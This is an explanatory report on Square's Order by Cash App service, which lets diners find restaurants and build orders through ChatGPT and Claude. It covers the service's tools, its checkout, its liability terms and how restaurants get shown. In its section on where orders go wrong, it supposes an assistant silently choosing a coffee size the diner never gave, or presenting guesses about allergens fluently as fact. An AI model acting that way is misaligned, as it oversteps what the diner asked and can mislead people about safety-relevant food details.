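# Square's ChatGPT app and Claude plugin for restaurant orders

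## What Square launched and who is involved

Order by Cash App is a food-ordering service that works inside AI assistants. The American payments company Square announced it on 1 July 2026 as an app for ChatGPT and a plugin for Claude. A person can ask either assistant for somewhere to eat, read a nearby restaurant's menu and put together an order in the same conversation. The available restaurants and cafes already use Square to take payments and orders.

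An AI assistant here means a conversational AI product that can also call outside services. If someone asks which falafel shops are open, the assistant can query a live list of restaurants instead of relying on what its model learned in training. The trade calls this kind of shopping agentic commerce, in which the assistant finds, compares, prepares or completes a purchase for a person. Square's *Show up and sell through AI*, a page for restaurant owners and other sellers, defines it similarly but says the assistant handles the checkout only "in some cases".

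Square announced the news through Business Wire at 9:00 a.m. Eastern time, and the full text appears in The Green Sheet's *Square integrates with ChatGPT, Claude to help sellers use AI* (2026). To qualify, a business must sell food or drink in the United States and have an activated profile on Square Online Ordering, Square's existing service for taking pickup and delivery orders over the internet. A cafe that uses Square only to take cards at the counter is not included. Shops and appointment-based businesses are not included yet either, though Square promises on its page to support them "soon". Square enrolled qualifying businesses automatically, and owners who object have to switch the feature off. Square also promised not to charge a marketplace commission, which is a share of the order's value taken in return for bringing in the customer.

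It is unclear how many restaurants this includes. Food On Demand (2026), a trade publication, reported that Square has more than 450,000 food and beverage customers. Square's release doesn't say how many have an active ordering profile, so 450,000 is at best an upper limit. Food was the obvious place for Square to start because food and beverage sellers account for about 35% of its payment volume, more than any other industry, according to Payments Dive, which cited the 2025 annual report of Square's parent company.

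### The companies and their systems

Square started in 2009 with a mobile card reader for small businesses and now has more than 4.5 million sellers. Its core product is the point of sale (POS), the software and hardware sellers use to record orders and take payment. Many restaurants add a kitchen display system, a screen that replaces paper tickets for cooks. Orders from ChatGPT and Claude appear on both systems alongside the restaurant's other online orders, so staff don't have to watch an extra tablet.

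Square belongs to Block, a listed company that also owns Cash App, the instalment-payment service Afterpay and the music service Tidal. People use Cash App to send, spend and store money, and it had 59 million monthly users in August 2026, according to Payments Dive. Block's customers therefore include both restaurants and the people who eat in them. In the new service, Square supplies the menus and sends orders to the kitchen, while diners see the Cash App name.

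OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each keep a public directory of outside services that users can add to their assistants. OpenAI began accepting submissions from developers in December 2025. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) includes ordering groceries as an example of what an app might do. Anthropic warns in its directory that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that they will work as intended. Square's release uses the word "partnerships", but it quotes only a Block executive and a coffee company's digital chief, and nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

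Claude connects to Square through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI assistants find and call functions on an outside server. Square runs a server with functions for finding nearby restaurants, creating a cart and similar tasks. The assistant gets the list of functions, selects the one that fits the request and sends it the details. Anthropic tells users that Claude can connect to any service that supports MCP, which explains how Square, a payments company, could add restaurant ordering to Claude.

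### App, plugin, connector

The names for these products vary. Square's July release called them a ChatGPT "app" and a Claude "plugin", but its page for sellers uses "plugin" for both and tells readers to find the ChatGPT one in the "app store". OpenAI also mixes the terms. On a help page about connected apps, it describes apps that reach its voice feature through "plugins". Anthropic lists the service as a "connector" titled *Order by Cash App*.

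The wording makes no practical difference to diners. They can find the service in either directory by searching for "Order by Cash App", since the listing's title doesn't include Square's name. They don't have to pay from a Cash App balance. In a version that Block's staff demonstrated in February 2026, the payment page also accepted Google Pay and credit cards.

### A tool for diners, and Square's other tools for sellers

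Diners add the app and type the requests. Sellers benefit if orders come, and don't need to install anything. Square does suggest one reason for an owner to add the app, which is to ask ChatGPT or Claude for their own restaurant and see what a customer would see. Much of the coverage nevertheless described the launch from the restaurant's side. The headline of Bacudo (2026), *Square launches ChatGPT app & Claude plugin for sellers*, fairly reflects Square's wording, since the release is about helping sellers "reach customers".

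The phrase "for sellers" is more confusing because Square also makes AI tools that sellers operate themselves, and one of them uses the same protocol and works with the same assistants. The Square MCP server connects an assistant to a seller's own Square account. The owner signs in and chooses what the assistant can access, which according to Square's documentation can include customers, orders, items and everything else available through Square's APIs. An owner could use it to ask Claude about last month's sales. Order by Cash App runs on a different server, and the functions in Anthropic's listing deal only with restaurants, menus and carts, so none of them would let a diner see a restaurant's accounts.

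Managerbot is a separate product, an assistant built into Square Dashboard, the website where sellers manage their business. Square opened it to most non-franchise US sellers in food, retail, health and beauty in the spring of 2026. It watches sales, labour costs and stock, drafts staff schedules and marketing campaigns, and acts only with the seller's approval. In November Square replaced it with Squaremates, which can take on longer jobs, such as finding customers who have stopped coming and preparing a discount to win them back. The same release introduced an improved Square MCP and a command-line tool for developers. US sellers pay nothing extra for any of these (FinWave Japan, *Square、AIエージェント「Squaremates」を米加盟店に一般提供、MCPとCLIも公開*, 2026).

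| Product | Who gives the instructions | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Order by Cash App | Diners, in ChatGPT or Claude | Restaurant listings, menus and carts |
| Square MCP server | Sellers and developers, in an AI tool of their choice | The seller's own Square account |
| Managerbot (from spring 2026) | Sellers, in Square Dashboard | Sales, stock, schedules, marketing |
| Squaremates (from November 2026) | Sellers, in Square Dashboard | The same areas, in longer multi-step jobs |

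Squaremates can make bulk changes to prices, descriptions and images in the catalog, Square's record of what a business sells and at what price. Order by Cash App draws its menus from the same catalog, so an owner who has Squaremates rewrite the lunch menu is presumably also changing what diners read in ChatGPT.

### Neighborhoods on Cash App

Block was already trying to connect Square's restaurants with Cash App's users before it turned to other companies' assistants. On 8 October 2025 it introduced Neighborhoods on Cash App, an ordering network inside its own payments app. Grassadonia (2025) makes the case for it in *Introducing Neighborhoods on Cash App* by pointing to the mobile apps of big coffee and fast-food chains, which hold customers' payment details and loyalty points and spare the chains from depending on outside marketplaces. A local cafe cannot afford to build such an app, and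 even if it could, few customers would keep dozens of separate apps and logins.

Block created Neighborhoods to get around this. Each seller gets a storefront under its own brand, which customers can open on the web or inside Cash App. Customers can order ahead, repeat an earlier order, collect rewards that are valid across the network and "follow" a business, which may then send them offers. Sellers pay a reduced processing fee on orders in the app. Rival POS companies already ran similar ordering marketplaces, and Restaurant Business' *Square launches a restaurant ordering network in Cash App* compared Neighborhoods with two of them, Local by Toast and SpotOn's GoTo Place. According to the article, Square had stored payments, network-wide rewards and a very large existing user base, which the other two lacked.

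In August 2026, Block (2026) announced that it had added 30,000 sellers to Neighborhoods, a nearly tenfold increase since June, but it declined to tell Payments Dive the total number enrolled. Block had made Neighborhoods available on more of its hardware and was expanding "auto-enablement" across the country, so the seller count is a poor measure of how many restaurants asked to join.

The same release led with a figure from the 44 sellers with the highest adoption, whose followers made 110% more transactions. Those followers had chosen to enrol and were likely to be fond of the business already, and Block says in a footnote that the difference is "not a measured effect of the program". By a broader and more modest measure, followers accounted for an average of 10% of a seller's payment volume after three quarters on Neighborhoods.

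### Public months before the announcement

The ordering service for AI assistants first appeared well before July, under the Neighborhoods name. *Order Lunch Without Leaving Your AI Agent* (O'Brien, 2026), posted on 25 February 2026, demonstrated a "Neighborhood" extension for goose, Block's own AI agent, which Block (2026) told shareholders it began developing in early 2024. O'Brien asked for a light, gluten-free lunch near an address in Manhattan, looked through a falafel shop's menu, filled a $17 cart and went to a Cash App page to pay. The extension had all the main parts of the July product, and anyone with goose could install it.

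Goose's *Cash App Extension* documentation also describes the service under a newer name, with much the same abilities and a new address on Square's server. The Claude connector uses the same address, according to *Order by Cash App Connector Risk*, an entry in the security company PromptArmor's catalogue of such connections. The entry lists Block as the author and 16 April 2026 as the date "added". PromptArmor does not explain whether this is when the connector entered Anthropic's directory or when PromptArmor recorded it, but either way the connector existed by mid-April, about eleven weeks before Square announced it.

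The earliest firm date for the ChatGPT app is still 1 July, so not all of the launch was a relabelling of something old. But the ordering service already existed by then and already included restaurants. Kale & Things and Ba'al Falafel, two New York businesses that came up in O'Brien's search, were open to orders through an AI agent more than four months before the press release. O'Brien does not mention how they came to be listed or whether their owners knew.

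### Partners Coffee

Square named one business that helped it prepare the integrations, Partners Coffee, a specialty coffee company from Brooklyn. Square said the two worked together to "develop and refine" the experience, and that Partners Coffee gave feedback on how AI assistants present a seller's information and what customers want to see. Andrew Costaris, Partners Coffee's digital vice president, said in the release that the company wants its cafes to be a break from busy lives and did not want technology to get in the way. He was confident that, with AI tools "working in the background", people were finding the business and it was becoming more efficient.

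That is more an endorsement than a test result. Square did not report how many orders Partners Coffee received through ChatGPT or Claude, how long the trial ran, how many cafes took part, or what changed because of the feedback. Digital Commerce 360's same-day report repeated the account without adding figures. Partners Coffee appeared again on 6 August, when Square (2026) extended Order by Cash App to a conversational feature in Google Maps. Costaris spoke of showing up accurately "wherever people are looking" and described each new channel as a chance to find more customers, but again did not say how many orders the company had received.

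## How an order passes from the chat to the kitchen

A lunch order from ChatGPT or Claude starts as a series of requests to Square's server. The customer then pays, on a separate page in the best-documented version, and the order arrives in the restaurant's own system as an ordinary online order.

### Adding the service and reading the tools

When diners add Order by Cash App to ChatGPT, OpenAI shows them the app's privacy policy and the types of data it may receive. They can then call up the app by typing @ and its name or by picking it from the tools menu. In December 2025 OpenAI was also experimenting with suggesting apps during relevant conversations, but in the FAQ on its *Agentic Commerce* page, Square advises owners who want to preview their restaurant in ChatGPT to mention Order by Cash App in the request. In Claude, they only need to add the service and ask for the restaurant.

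The assistant can now read the list of tools, which are the functions on Square's MCP server. The model relies heavily on the tools' descriptions when it chooses one, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require each description to explain what the tool does, when to use it and what its limits are. A single request to a tool is called a tool call.

Anthropic lists seven tools for the Claude version by name only. The descriptions below are inferences from the names, the short text in the listing and the documentation for goose.

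| Tool | What it appears to do |
|---|---|
| discover-nearby-restaurants | Finds restaurants near a place, with filters such as cuisine or brand |
| get-single-menu | Fetches one restaurant's menu as text for the model |
| get-multiple-menus | Fetches several menus so that the model can compare them |
| get-single-menu-view | Shows the diner one menu in an interactive panel |
| get-restaurant-ordering-view | Opens an interactive panel for choosing dishes from one restaurant |
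| create-cart | Puts items, options and quantities in a cart and returns a way to pay |
| app_create-cart | Does the same when the diner uses the panel instead of typing |

The last of these is the least certain, because Square doesn't explain the "app_" prefix. However, a panel inside a chat can make tool calls. OpenAI's *Checkout API reference*, a guide for developers who sell things through ChatGPT, includes an example in which the customer presses a button in such a panel and the developer's server then receives a tool call. A separate cart tool for the panel would fit that pattern.

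Judging by their names, none of the seven tools takes payment, checks on an order, cancels it or requests a refund, so Claude has no listed way to find out from Square whether the food is ready after a customer has paid. PromptArmor classifies the connector's permissions as "read and write". The write permission is presumably for creating carts, since the other listed tools only look things up.

### A $14.98 lunch

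In one order that goose's developers documented in detail, a user asks for restaurants near 375 West Broadway in New York that are open now and serve something quick and healthy. The search can filter by cuisine, brand name, whether a place is open, or a loose description of what the person feels like eating.

The results list four places, each with a street address, opening hours and a line about the food. goose recommends two, Ba'al Falafel and Kale & Things, and offers to show either menu. The user asks for the full menu of Ba'al Falafel at 71 Sullivan Street. The menu has a short list of recommended dishes at the top and sections for sandwiches, salads, soups and drinks. Every item has a price and a description.

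The user then asks goose to add a Classic Falafel Sandwich at $9.99 and a Ginger Lemonade at $4.99. The two menu prices add up to $14.98, but the developers don't show the finished cart or a total. They explain that goose selects the items, options and quantities, and gives the user a link to pay through Cash App.

The charge would probably be higher than $14.98. According to Square's *Set up and manage your online ordering profile*, automatic sales tax is on by default for pickup and delivery orders, and restaurants can add service charges and ask for a tip.

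### Text for the model and a panel for the diner

The menu reaches goose as structured text, with each dish under a heading and its price beside it. The text stays in the conversation, so the model can reread it as needed. According to its developers, goose can answer questions such as "which items are under $10?" without another tool call. For this menu, the answer is the falafel sandwich, the lentil soup and both drinks. If the server had returned only a link, the assistant would have had to open the page and work out which price belonged to which dish.

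Their other example, "what's vegetarian?", is harder to answer because nothing on the sample menu is labeled vegetarian. The menu shows that the Shawarma Wrap contains chicken, but calling the lentil soup vegetarian means assuming it has no chicken stock. Structured text makes the restaurant's information easy to sort and filter but doesn't fill in missing details, and a fluent answer can hide which parts are guesses.

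Text is also a clumsy way to choose between a dozen toppings. According to Anthropic's listing, an "interactive ordering view" opens inside the chat if the user's version of Claude, such as a phone app, supports it. PromptArmor likewise labels the connector an "MCP App", the protocol's term for a service that can give the assistant an interface to display as well as data.

Neither Anthropic nor Square describes the panel in detail. Panels like this usually let the diner tap a dish and pick options from a list, so the exact choice goes to the server and the model doesn't have to interpret a request like "the big one, no onions". The diner can also see options they might not have thought to ask about. On a client that can't display the panel, the text menu should still work.

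### Three degrees of ordering in a chat

Companies use "ordering in a chat" to mean three different things. The assistant may only recommend a restaurant, and perhaps a dish, leaving the customer to walk in, phone or open the restaurant's website. It may also put the order together and send the customer to another page or app to pay, which is called a checkout hand-off. Or the customer may pay inside the chat, confirming the charge without leaving the conversation.

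According to Square's FAQ, customers may complete the purchase in the AI tool or go to the restaurant's ordering page and find their items already there. Square says the experience varies by AI tool, but doesn't specify which assistants use which kind of checkout.

Anthropic's listing in Claude's directory uses bolder wording, saying that users can find restaurants, customise an order and "check out, all in the conversation". This may still mean paying through a link rather than inside the chat. The introduction to the goose documentation similarly says users can complete checkout "all conversationally", and the same page later describes the checkout as a payment link. Block is behind both versions, and they share a server. The lack of a payment tool also suggests that Claude users pay through a link, though the interactive panel could contain its own payment form.

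For ChatGPT the best evidence is OpenAI's general rules. The company's checkout reference describes three arrangements:

- With external checkout, the plugin sends the customer to the seller's own website or app to pay. OpenAI recommends this for most developers.
- With saved payment methods, the plugin shows cards that the customer has already stored with the seller, and the customer confirms the purchase in ChatGPT. The plugin can't collect a new card this way.
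- With the ChatGPT payment sheet, ChatGPT displays the payment form itself and sends the developer's server a token, a code that stands in for the chosen payment method. Only selected marketplaces can use this, in a private beta.

The plugin guidelines are stricter and make external checkout "the required approach" for everyone outside the beta. This seems to conflict with the saved-card option, which OpenAI still documents. That option could suit Block because many diners already have payment details stored with Cash App, but nothing Square or OpenAI has published shows Order by Cash App using it. Before the launch, OpenAI had also told developers that they could link to their own sites or apps to sell physical goods, which suggests a hand-off.

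| Assistant | What the documentation supports | Payment inside the chat |
|---|---|---|
| goose | A prepared cart and a Cash App payment link | Not documented |
| ChatGPT | A prepared cart and a hand-off, under OpenAI's general rules | Possible with saved cards, but not documented for this app |
| Claude | Restaurant search, menus and a prepared cart | Suggested by the directory listing, with no payment tool on the list |

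The safest description of the service in all three is therefore that it prepares a cart and hands the diner off to check out. The diner sees one extra page between the chat and being charged, which is useful when the assistant has made a mistake.

### From payment to the kitchen

Square says an order goes to the restaurant's system once the customer places it. Until then there is only a cart, and if the customer closes the payment page, the kitchen presumably never receives the order.

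The link opens a page on the restaurant's online ordering profile, a branded site that Square builds from the restaurant's menus. The site can include a field for notes to the restaurant, and it shows customers the restaurant's policies, such as those on cancellations and refunds, while they order. Square advertises the checkout as "powered by Cash App".

After payment, the order goes through Square Online Ordering to the POS and the kitchen display. destinationCRM's *Square Introduces ChatGPT and Claude Integrations* and Bacudo both describe this route, but they follow Square's announcement closely and neither reports watching an order go through. The design is at least plausible, because Square already uses this route for web orders and only the starting point, the chat, is new. An order placed through Claude should look the same to the cook as any other order.

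Square tells owners that AI orders will appear in Square Dashboard, Square for Restaurants or the POS, each with a tag for its source. Square's *Troubleshoot your ordering profile* explains how to find an order under Transactions and check its source, for instance to see whether someone placed it in Cash App or on the restaurant's web profile, which affects the processing fee. Square hasn't published the labels it uses for AI orders, so it isn't clear whether an owner can tell ChatGPT's orders from Claude's. The tag only identifies the source of an order, so if ChatGPT recommends a cafe and the person walks over and pays at the counter, the sale looks like any other.

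### Where an order can go wrong

Square hasn't explained what its server does when an order has a problem, but we can work out at which steps there is enough information to detect one.

Suppose Ba'al Falafel sells its last bowl of lentil soup five minutes after goose fetches the menu. Square says assistants read from a live catalog that includes availability, but the copy of the menu in the conversation still lists the soup. Square could catch the error when goose contacts it again to create the cart, or later on the payment page. Both checks depend on someone at the restaurant having marked the soup as sold out. Otherwise, the order goes through, the cook discovers the problem, and the restaurant has to offer a substitute or a refund. If the problems are severe, staff can pause all online orders from the POS.

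Software has more trouble catching a mix-up between two branches with the same name. In goose's example, the search results include addresses and the user repeats one when asking for the menu, which makes clear which shop they mean. Someone who asks only for "a latte from the place on Broadway" leaves the choice to the assistant. ChatGPT may have less information than goose to make that choice. OpenAI tells developers to use the approximate location that ChatGPT provides and not to request addresses or GPS coordinates, and an approximate location won't distinguish between two cafes four blocks apart.

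The assistant could avoid sending an order to the wrong branch by asking which one the customer means. If it doesn't ask, the cart might still fail, since Square lets restaurants assign items to individual locations and the wrong branch may not sell the item. Otherwise, it is up to the customer to check the address before paying. The kitchen staff can't catch the mistake because the order looks normal to them, so they make it while the customer goes to the other branch.

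In the third case, the order is missing a required option, such as the size of a coffee or the dressing for a salad. Square's catalog stores these choices as modifiers and makes them available to assistants. goose's sample menu doesn't show any modifiers, so a model given only that text would have no indication that a choice is required. The cart tool could reject the incomplete item with a message about what is missing, and the assistant could then ask the diner. OpenAI requires plugins to handle errors with clear messages or some fallback. The interactive panel could prevent the problem by requiring the diner to choose before continuing.

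It would be worse if the model filled in the missing choice itself. If it picks "small" for someone who wanted a large coffee, the cart is still complete and valid, so no later check will catch the error, and the diner has to notice it on the payment page.

A request for a "nut-free" lunch is the most serious of the four cases, and also the one where the software can do least. goose's developers advertise menus with calories and allergen information, and their first sample prompt is for a nut-free lunch that arrives before a 2 p.m. flight. Yet their sample menu contains no calorie counts and no allergen labels. The word "walnuts" appears once, in the description of the Beets Apple Salad. A model could sensibly rule out the salad, but it couldn't tell whether there are nuts in the Mediterranean Bowl, whose description lists falafel, hummus, tabbouleh, greens and tahini dressing, or whether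 the cooks prepare both dishes on the same board. (Tahini is sesame, which is a different allergen and a separate problem for some customers.)

If a restaurant enters allergens for every dish and Square passes them on, the menu step could catch more unsafe dishes. An assistant could also distinguish "the menu doesn't mention nuts" from "nut-free". Neither would rule out contact with nuts in the kitchen, which only the restaurant can judge. A diner can mention the allergy in the checkout notes if the restaurant has switched them on, but by then they are about to pay for food that may be unsafe. Calling the restaurant first is much better. The flight poses a similar but smaller problem, because the sample menu has no delivery times either.

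### Who answers for a mistake

Cash App's (2024) terms of service, last updated in June 2026, treat a purchase on an ordering profile as a transaction between the customer and the restaurant. Restaurants are "exclusively responsible" for fulfilment, refunds, disputes and customer support, so a customer who receives the wrong dish has to take it up with the restaurant.

Square's *Neighborhoods on Cash App Seller Terms and Conditions* (2025) makes restaurants responsible for any order placed through their ordering profile and requires them to list a way for customers to reach them. Square wrote those terms for restaurants in its Neighborhoods network before it launched the app and plugin, and they don't mention ChatGPT or Claude. Orders from the assistants go through the same profiles, so the clause probably covers those orders, at least for restaurants in the network. An owner whom Square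 enrolled automatically may therefore be responsible for orders from a channel they have never looked at.

Refunds start with the restaurant too, under whatever policy it displays at checkout. For problems with the payment itself, customers who paid by card have to go to the card issuer. Customers must report errors in Cash App's own payment services, such as a duplicate Cash App Pay charge, to Cash App within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. Cash App normally decides within 10 business days but can take 45 days, or 90 for some transactions. Complaining to the restaurant doesn't count as notifying Cash App, so someone with such an error should contact both. Asking the assistant for a refund probably won't help, since Claude's tool list doesn't include one for refunds and OpenAI leaves refunds on external checkouts entirely to the seller's side.

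The terms are much less helpful to the customer when the assistant makes the mistake. If it orders a small coffee instead of a large one, the restaurant that makes what's on the ticket has little reason besides goodwill to give a refund. The customer can't expect much from the AI company either. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users are solely responsible for what they do through apps and use them at their own risk. A separate clause on features that act for users also makes them responsible for purchases and directs them to raise errors with their bank or payment provider. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly make users responsible for the actions Claude takes for them and warn that those actions may contain errors.

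Wrong information about allergens matters far more than a mistake in a $5 coffee order, and responsibility for it depends on where it came from. If the restaurant left walnuts out of its description, the error is the restaurant's, and Square's seller terms disclaim liability for misleading statements about a restaurant's products in Square's marketing. If the restaurant described the dish correctly and the model missed the walnuts, the AI companies' disclaimers are relevant. Anthropic tells users not to rely on Claude's answers without checking them independently, and limits its total liability to $100 or six months of the user's payments, whichever is greater.

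If the owner had one of Square's AI tools write the menu, the tool could have invented a claim such as "nut-free" in a description. Square's AI terms (2026) make the user of such a tool responsible for checking its output, so the owner would be responsible for catching the error. The terms don't name Order by Cash App, so it is less clear whether they also cover diners who use it.

These documents only divide responsibility by contract, and the order clauses don't mention allergens. Someone who had a severe allergic reaction might still have a claim under consumer protection or injury law, whatever terms they had accepted. Anthropic and Square both disclaim liability only as far as the law allows.

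## How a restaurant comes to be shown

Square's page for sellers promises that when someone asks ChatGPT or Claude where to eat nearby, "your Square listings put your business in the recommendation". This can happen only if Square includes the restaurant in the service and the diner has Order by Cash App or accepts the assistant's suggestion to add it. The assistant then has to use the app to answer the question, and the restaurant has to appear high enough in the results for the diner to notice it. Owners can opt out of being included, but they have little control over the other steps.

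| What has to happen | Who decides | What an owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Square includes the restaurant | Square, by default | Opt out in Square Dashboard |
| The diner adds the app | The diner, sometimes after a suggestion in the chat | Tell customers about it |
| The assistant uses the app | The model, under OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules | Nothing directly |
| The restaurant appears near the top | Square's search, then the model | Keep the menu and hours accurate, with unknown effect |

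### Enrolment and the way out

In its launch release, Square (2026) described the sellers it enrolled as "live immediately". To leave, an owner opens Square Dashboard, chooses Online Channels and then AI assistants, and switches the feature off, according to the last answer in the FAQ on Square's seller page. Square doesn't say whether each assistant or each branch has its own switch, or how soon a restaurant disappears from the results.

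Owners can also turn off ordering on their online ordering profile, but that stops orders from the restaurant's own web link too.

Square is also working with Amazon to bring sellers into Alexa+, and says sellers will be visible in new AI channels without having to manage each one. This suggests that Square will enrol them by default there too, although the release doesn't say so outright. Ask Maps, the conversational feature in Google Maps, instead requires owners to connect a Google Business Profile and enable Order with Google before they can take orders. A cafe whose owner has done nothing could therefore be open for orders in ChatGPT but not in Ask Maps.

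### Getting the app in front of diners

Enrolment puts a restaurant in Square's list, but most ChatGPT users have no reason to know the list exists, and they have to install the plugin before they can use it. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, they may find the plugin by browsing categories such as Popular and New & Noteworthy, or ChatGPT may suggest it during a conversation.

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was experimenting with signals for choosing what to suggest, such as the context of the conversation, how people use an app, and the user's preferences. *Apps SDK*, its guide for developers, adds that useful apps with satisfied users "may be eligible" for a place in the directory or for proactive suggestions. OpenAI doesn't publish a threshold or say how much each signal counts.

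Developers have complained that ChatGPT rarely shows their apps. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, someone who appears to work for OpenAI described the directory listings as "fairly manual". One developer estimated that about five million people a week asked ChatGPT questions that closely matched their app, yet only about 50 people a day used it, and that number later fell to one or two. Developers with busy apps have less reason to post there, and Block can promote its app in ways that a small developer can't. Still, the complaints suggest that a directory listing doesn't guarantee that people will use an app.

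Claude has a similar system with somewhat clearer rules. Anthropic makes every connector in its directory eligible for suggestions in the chat and ranks the directory by usage. Anthropic says a connector's review label also affects how people discover it. A "Verified" connector has passed Anthropic's tests of its tools, while a "Community" one has only been screened. None of this ranks restaurants, so if Order by Cash App rises in the directory, every restaurant on it benefits equally.

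### When the assistant uses it

OpenAI says that once a diner has installed the plugin, ChatGPT uses it automatically when it is relevant to a request. It may not do so reliably. In *Golden prompt set for ChatGPT Apps*, another forum thread, a developer reported that ChatGPT called their travel app correctly when they typed its name but rarely did so when they wrote "I want to book a trip". The same requests worked in a separate testing tool. This is one developer's experience with one app, and ChatGPT may have improved since, but a cafe could have the same problem. If someone asks for a good lunch nearby, ChatGPT could answer from a web search without using Square's live menus.

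In Claude, whether a restaurant is shown may depend on whether ordering lunch counts as shopping. Anthropic tells users that Claude can suggest a connector they haven't named, "unless it's for shopping". If a takeaway order counts, Claude won't suggest Order by Cash App to people who have never heard of it. But Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps* describes a user who has connected the grocery service Instacart and asks for help with dinner, and Claude can start building a cart. Perhaps the shopping rule applies only to apps the user hasn't connected yet, but Anthropic doesn't explain how this example and the shopping rule fit together.

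Square's plugin also competes with other services in Claude. Anthropic's *New connectors in Claude for everyday life* lists Uber Eats, the reservation service Resy and TripAdvisor, among others. For some kinds of request, including restaurant bookings, Claude shows the connectors that fit and waits for the user to pick one. It can skip this step if the user names a connector or has used it for the same kind of request before, so the app someone uses for a first lunch order has an advantage with the second. Anthropic says it orders the choices by likely usefulness and accepts no payment for recommendations.

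Square can't instruct the models to prefer its app. OpenAI prohibits plugin text that manipulates how the model chooses between plugins. Its developer guide also rules out promotional tool names such as "best" and descriptions that encourage the model to call a tool too broadly.

The preview that Square recommends to owners is therefore a poor test of whether new customers will find their restaurants. An owner who asks for the app by name can confirm that the restaurant is listed and check its menu, but bypasses everything that might stop a new customer from seeing it.

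### Which restaurants come first

Square hasn't published how its search ranks restaurants. Likely factors are distance, opening hours and whether a restaurant serves the requested cuisine. The search could also use popularity, past orders or how complete a menu is, but owners have no way to find out.

The model then selects which of the search results to recommend. In the goose example, the search returned four restaurants and the assistant recommended two. The other two had also met every condition that Square controls. Even if Square published its sorting rules, owners would still not know how ChatGPT or Claude chooses from the results.

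Two people on the same street may also get different answers. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, an app may use the user's approximate location, relevant parts of the conversation and, if memory is switched on, things ChatGPT remembers about the user. Someone who once mentioned being vegan might see different lunch places from a colleague at the next desk. OpenAI describes these as general abilities of apps, and Square doesn't say which of them Order by Cash App uses.

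It is also unclear whether a restaurant could pay for a better position. Anthropic promises no paid placement in the apps Claude recommends, but doesn't mention the order of restaurants inside an app. OpenAI bans advertisements in apps, and the ban would probably cover an openly sponsored listing. Square doesn't advertise a way to buy a higher position, but hasn't ruled one out.

Square shows owners the source of each order, which it says gives them "clear insight" into how the new channels perform. The source label covers only sales, and Square doesn't mention any report of how often a restaurant appeared in a search or how often the assistant passed over it. An owner with no orders from ChatGPT therefore can't tell whether nobody nearby has the app, ChatGPT isn't calling it, or the restaurant always ranks low in the results.

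### What experiments on AI shoppers found

Researchers have tested how AI models choose between sellers, though in simulated markets rather than on Square's service. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had models from several companies buy products from it. They randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, reviews and labels so they could measure each one's effect separately.

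All the models favoured the top row of the page but differed in which column they preferred. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to choose ones that the platform endorsed. Lower prices and better ratings helped, as they do with human shoppers, but how much they helped varied widely between models. The researchers also had an AI agent make small changes to a seller's product descriptions to suit the AI buyers, which could substantially increase the seller's share of purchases.

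*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, comes closer to Square's case. It describes a simulated market in which 100 AI agents bought on behalf of customers and 300 sold on behalf of businesses, including restaurants. The strongest models made nearly the best possible choices when the search worked ideally, but performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first proposal it received, so a quick reply helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as better quality did.

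The 10-to-30 figure shouldn't be applied to Square, because it comes from a market where businesses' agents raced to send offers. Square's restaurants have no agents, and one server returns all the results. The mock shop is also an imperfect match, since its models looked at a grid of products on a web page, while Square's search can return text. In a real search for lunch, distance and opening hours eliminate most places before the model chooses, and a person usually makes the final decision. Both studies used 2025 models, which newer ones have replaced.

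The effect of position is more likely to carry over, at least in some form. When a model names only two of four restaurants, the order in which it reads them could easily influence which two it picks. The size of the effect is unknown and could change whenever OpenAI or Anthropic updates a model. Square could measure it with little effort by giving an assistant the same restaurants in a different order a few hundred times and counting its recommendations.

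The finding about descriptions may matter more to owners, because they control that text. A cafe can rewrite "house salad" as "fresh, healthy salad, ready in five minutes", and Squaremates can make such changes across a whole menu. If this works, restaurants that write for the models will take customers from equally good ones that don't. OpenAI's fair-play rule doesn't clearly forbid this, because it covers competition between plugins, not between restaurants within one.

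### Square's case for enrolling everyone

Square defends automatic enrolment by arguing that it would be a waste to make each owner sign up. It says that most small and mid-size businesses lack the engineers or budget to build their own connections to AI assistants, that it already has their menus, hours and ordering pages, and that the listing costs them nothing extra.

The claim about engineers is hard to dispute, since a cafe with six employees isn't going to run its own server for ChatGPT. But this only explains why Square should build the connection. Square could have built the same connection and let owners turn it on with a button, which wouldn't require a restaurant to have engineers either. To justify turning it on for everyone, Square also needs to assume that most owners would agree if asked but would never get around to pressing the button.

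That assumption is plausible for a free source of orders. Busy people leave settings alone, so a low opt-out rate wouldn't be good evidence that owners approve. Many owners may never have opened the page with the opt-out switch.

### Old menus and wrong pickup times

The claim that the data already exist has some merit, especially for restaurants. EMARKETER's *Square boosts food and beverage sellers through ChatGPT and Claude discoverability* suggests that Square may have started with food because menus avoid many of the problems of tracking retail stock, which small shops often do across several systems. A sandwich shop, for example, has perhaps forty items and can make most of them again the next day.

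A restaurant can have its hours and menu in Square and still show diners the wrong hours or an incomplete menu. Some restaurants have both a Square Online website and an ordering profile, and Square warns that changes to pickup and delivery hours on the website don't carry over to the profile. An owner who shortens the website's hours for a holiday could still receive orders through Claude that evening. Customers also won't see a dish unless the owner assigns both the dish and its menu to the ordering profile, and assigns the dish to the right location.

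At least one seller had run into the limits of these profiles before the launch. In the Square community forum thread *CashApp ordering profile not matching Fulfillment calculator dates* (jwroa31), the seller needed seven days' notice for every order and handed orders over only on Tuesdays and Saturdays, but the profile offered pickup the next day. A Square moderator replied that the profile's pickup settings were "a bit limited" and that preparation time was the only control over when buyers could schedule a pickup. The exchange appears to date from November 2025, so Square may have added better controls since.

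*Join our Alpha for AI-powered Voice Ordering*, a forum thread started by senem and LaurenSQ, contains similar complaints about a Square service that answers a restaurant's phone and takes orders through the same profiles. A pizza seller in Ohio reported that the profile charged sales tax on takeaway orders that should have been tax-free. Square's staff said profiles used the restaurant's in-person tax settings but would soon be able to use its online ones. A deli owner updated the day's soups, but hours later the phone assistant still said it didn't know what they were.

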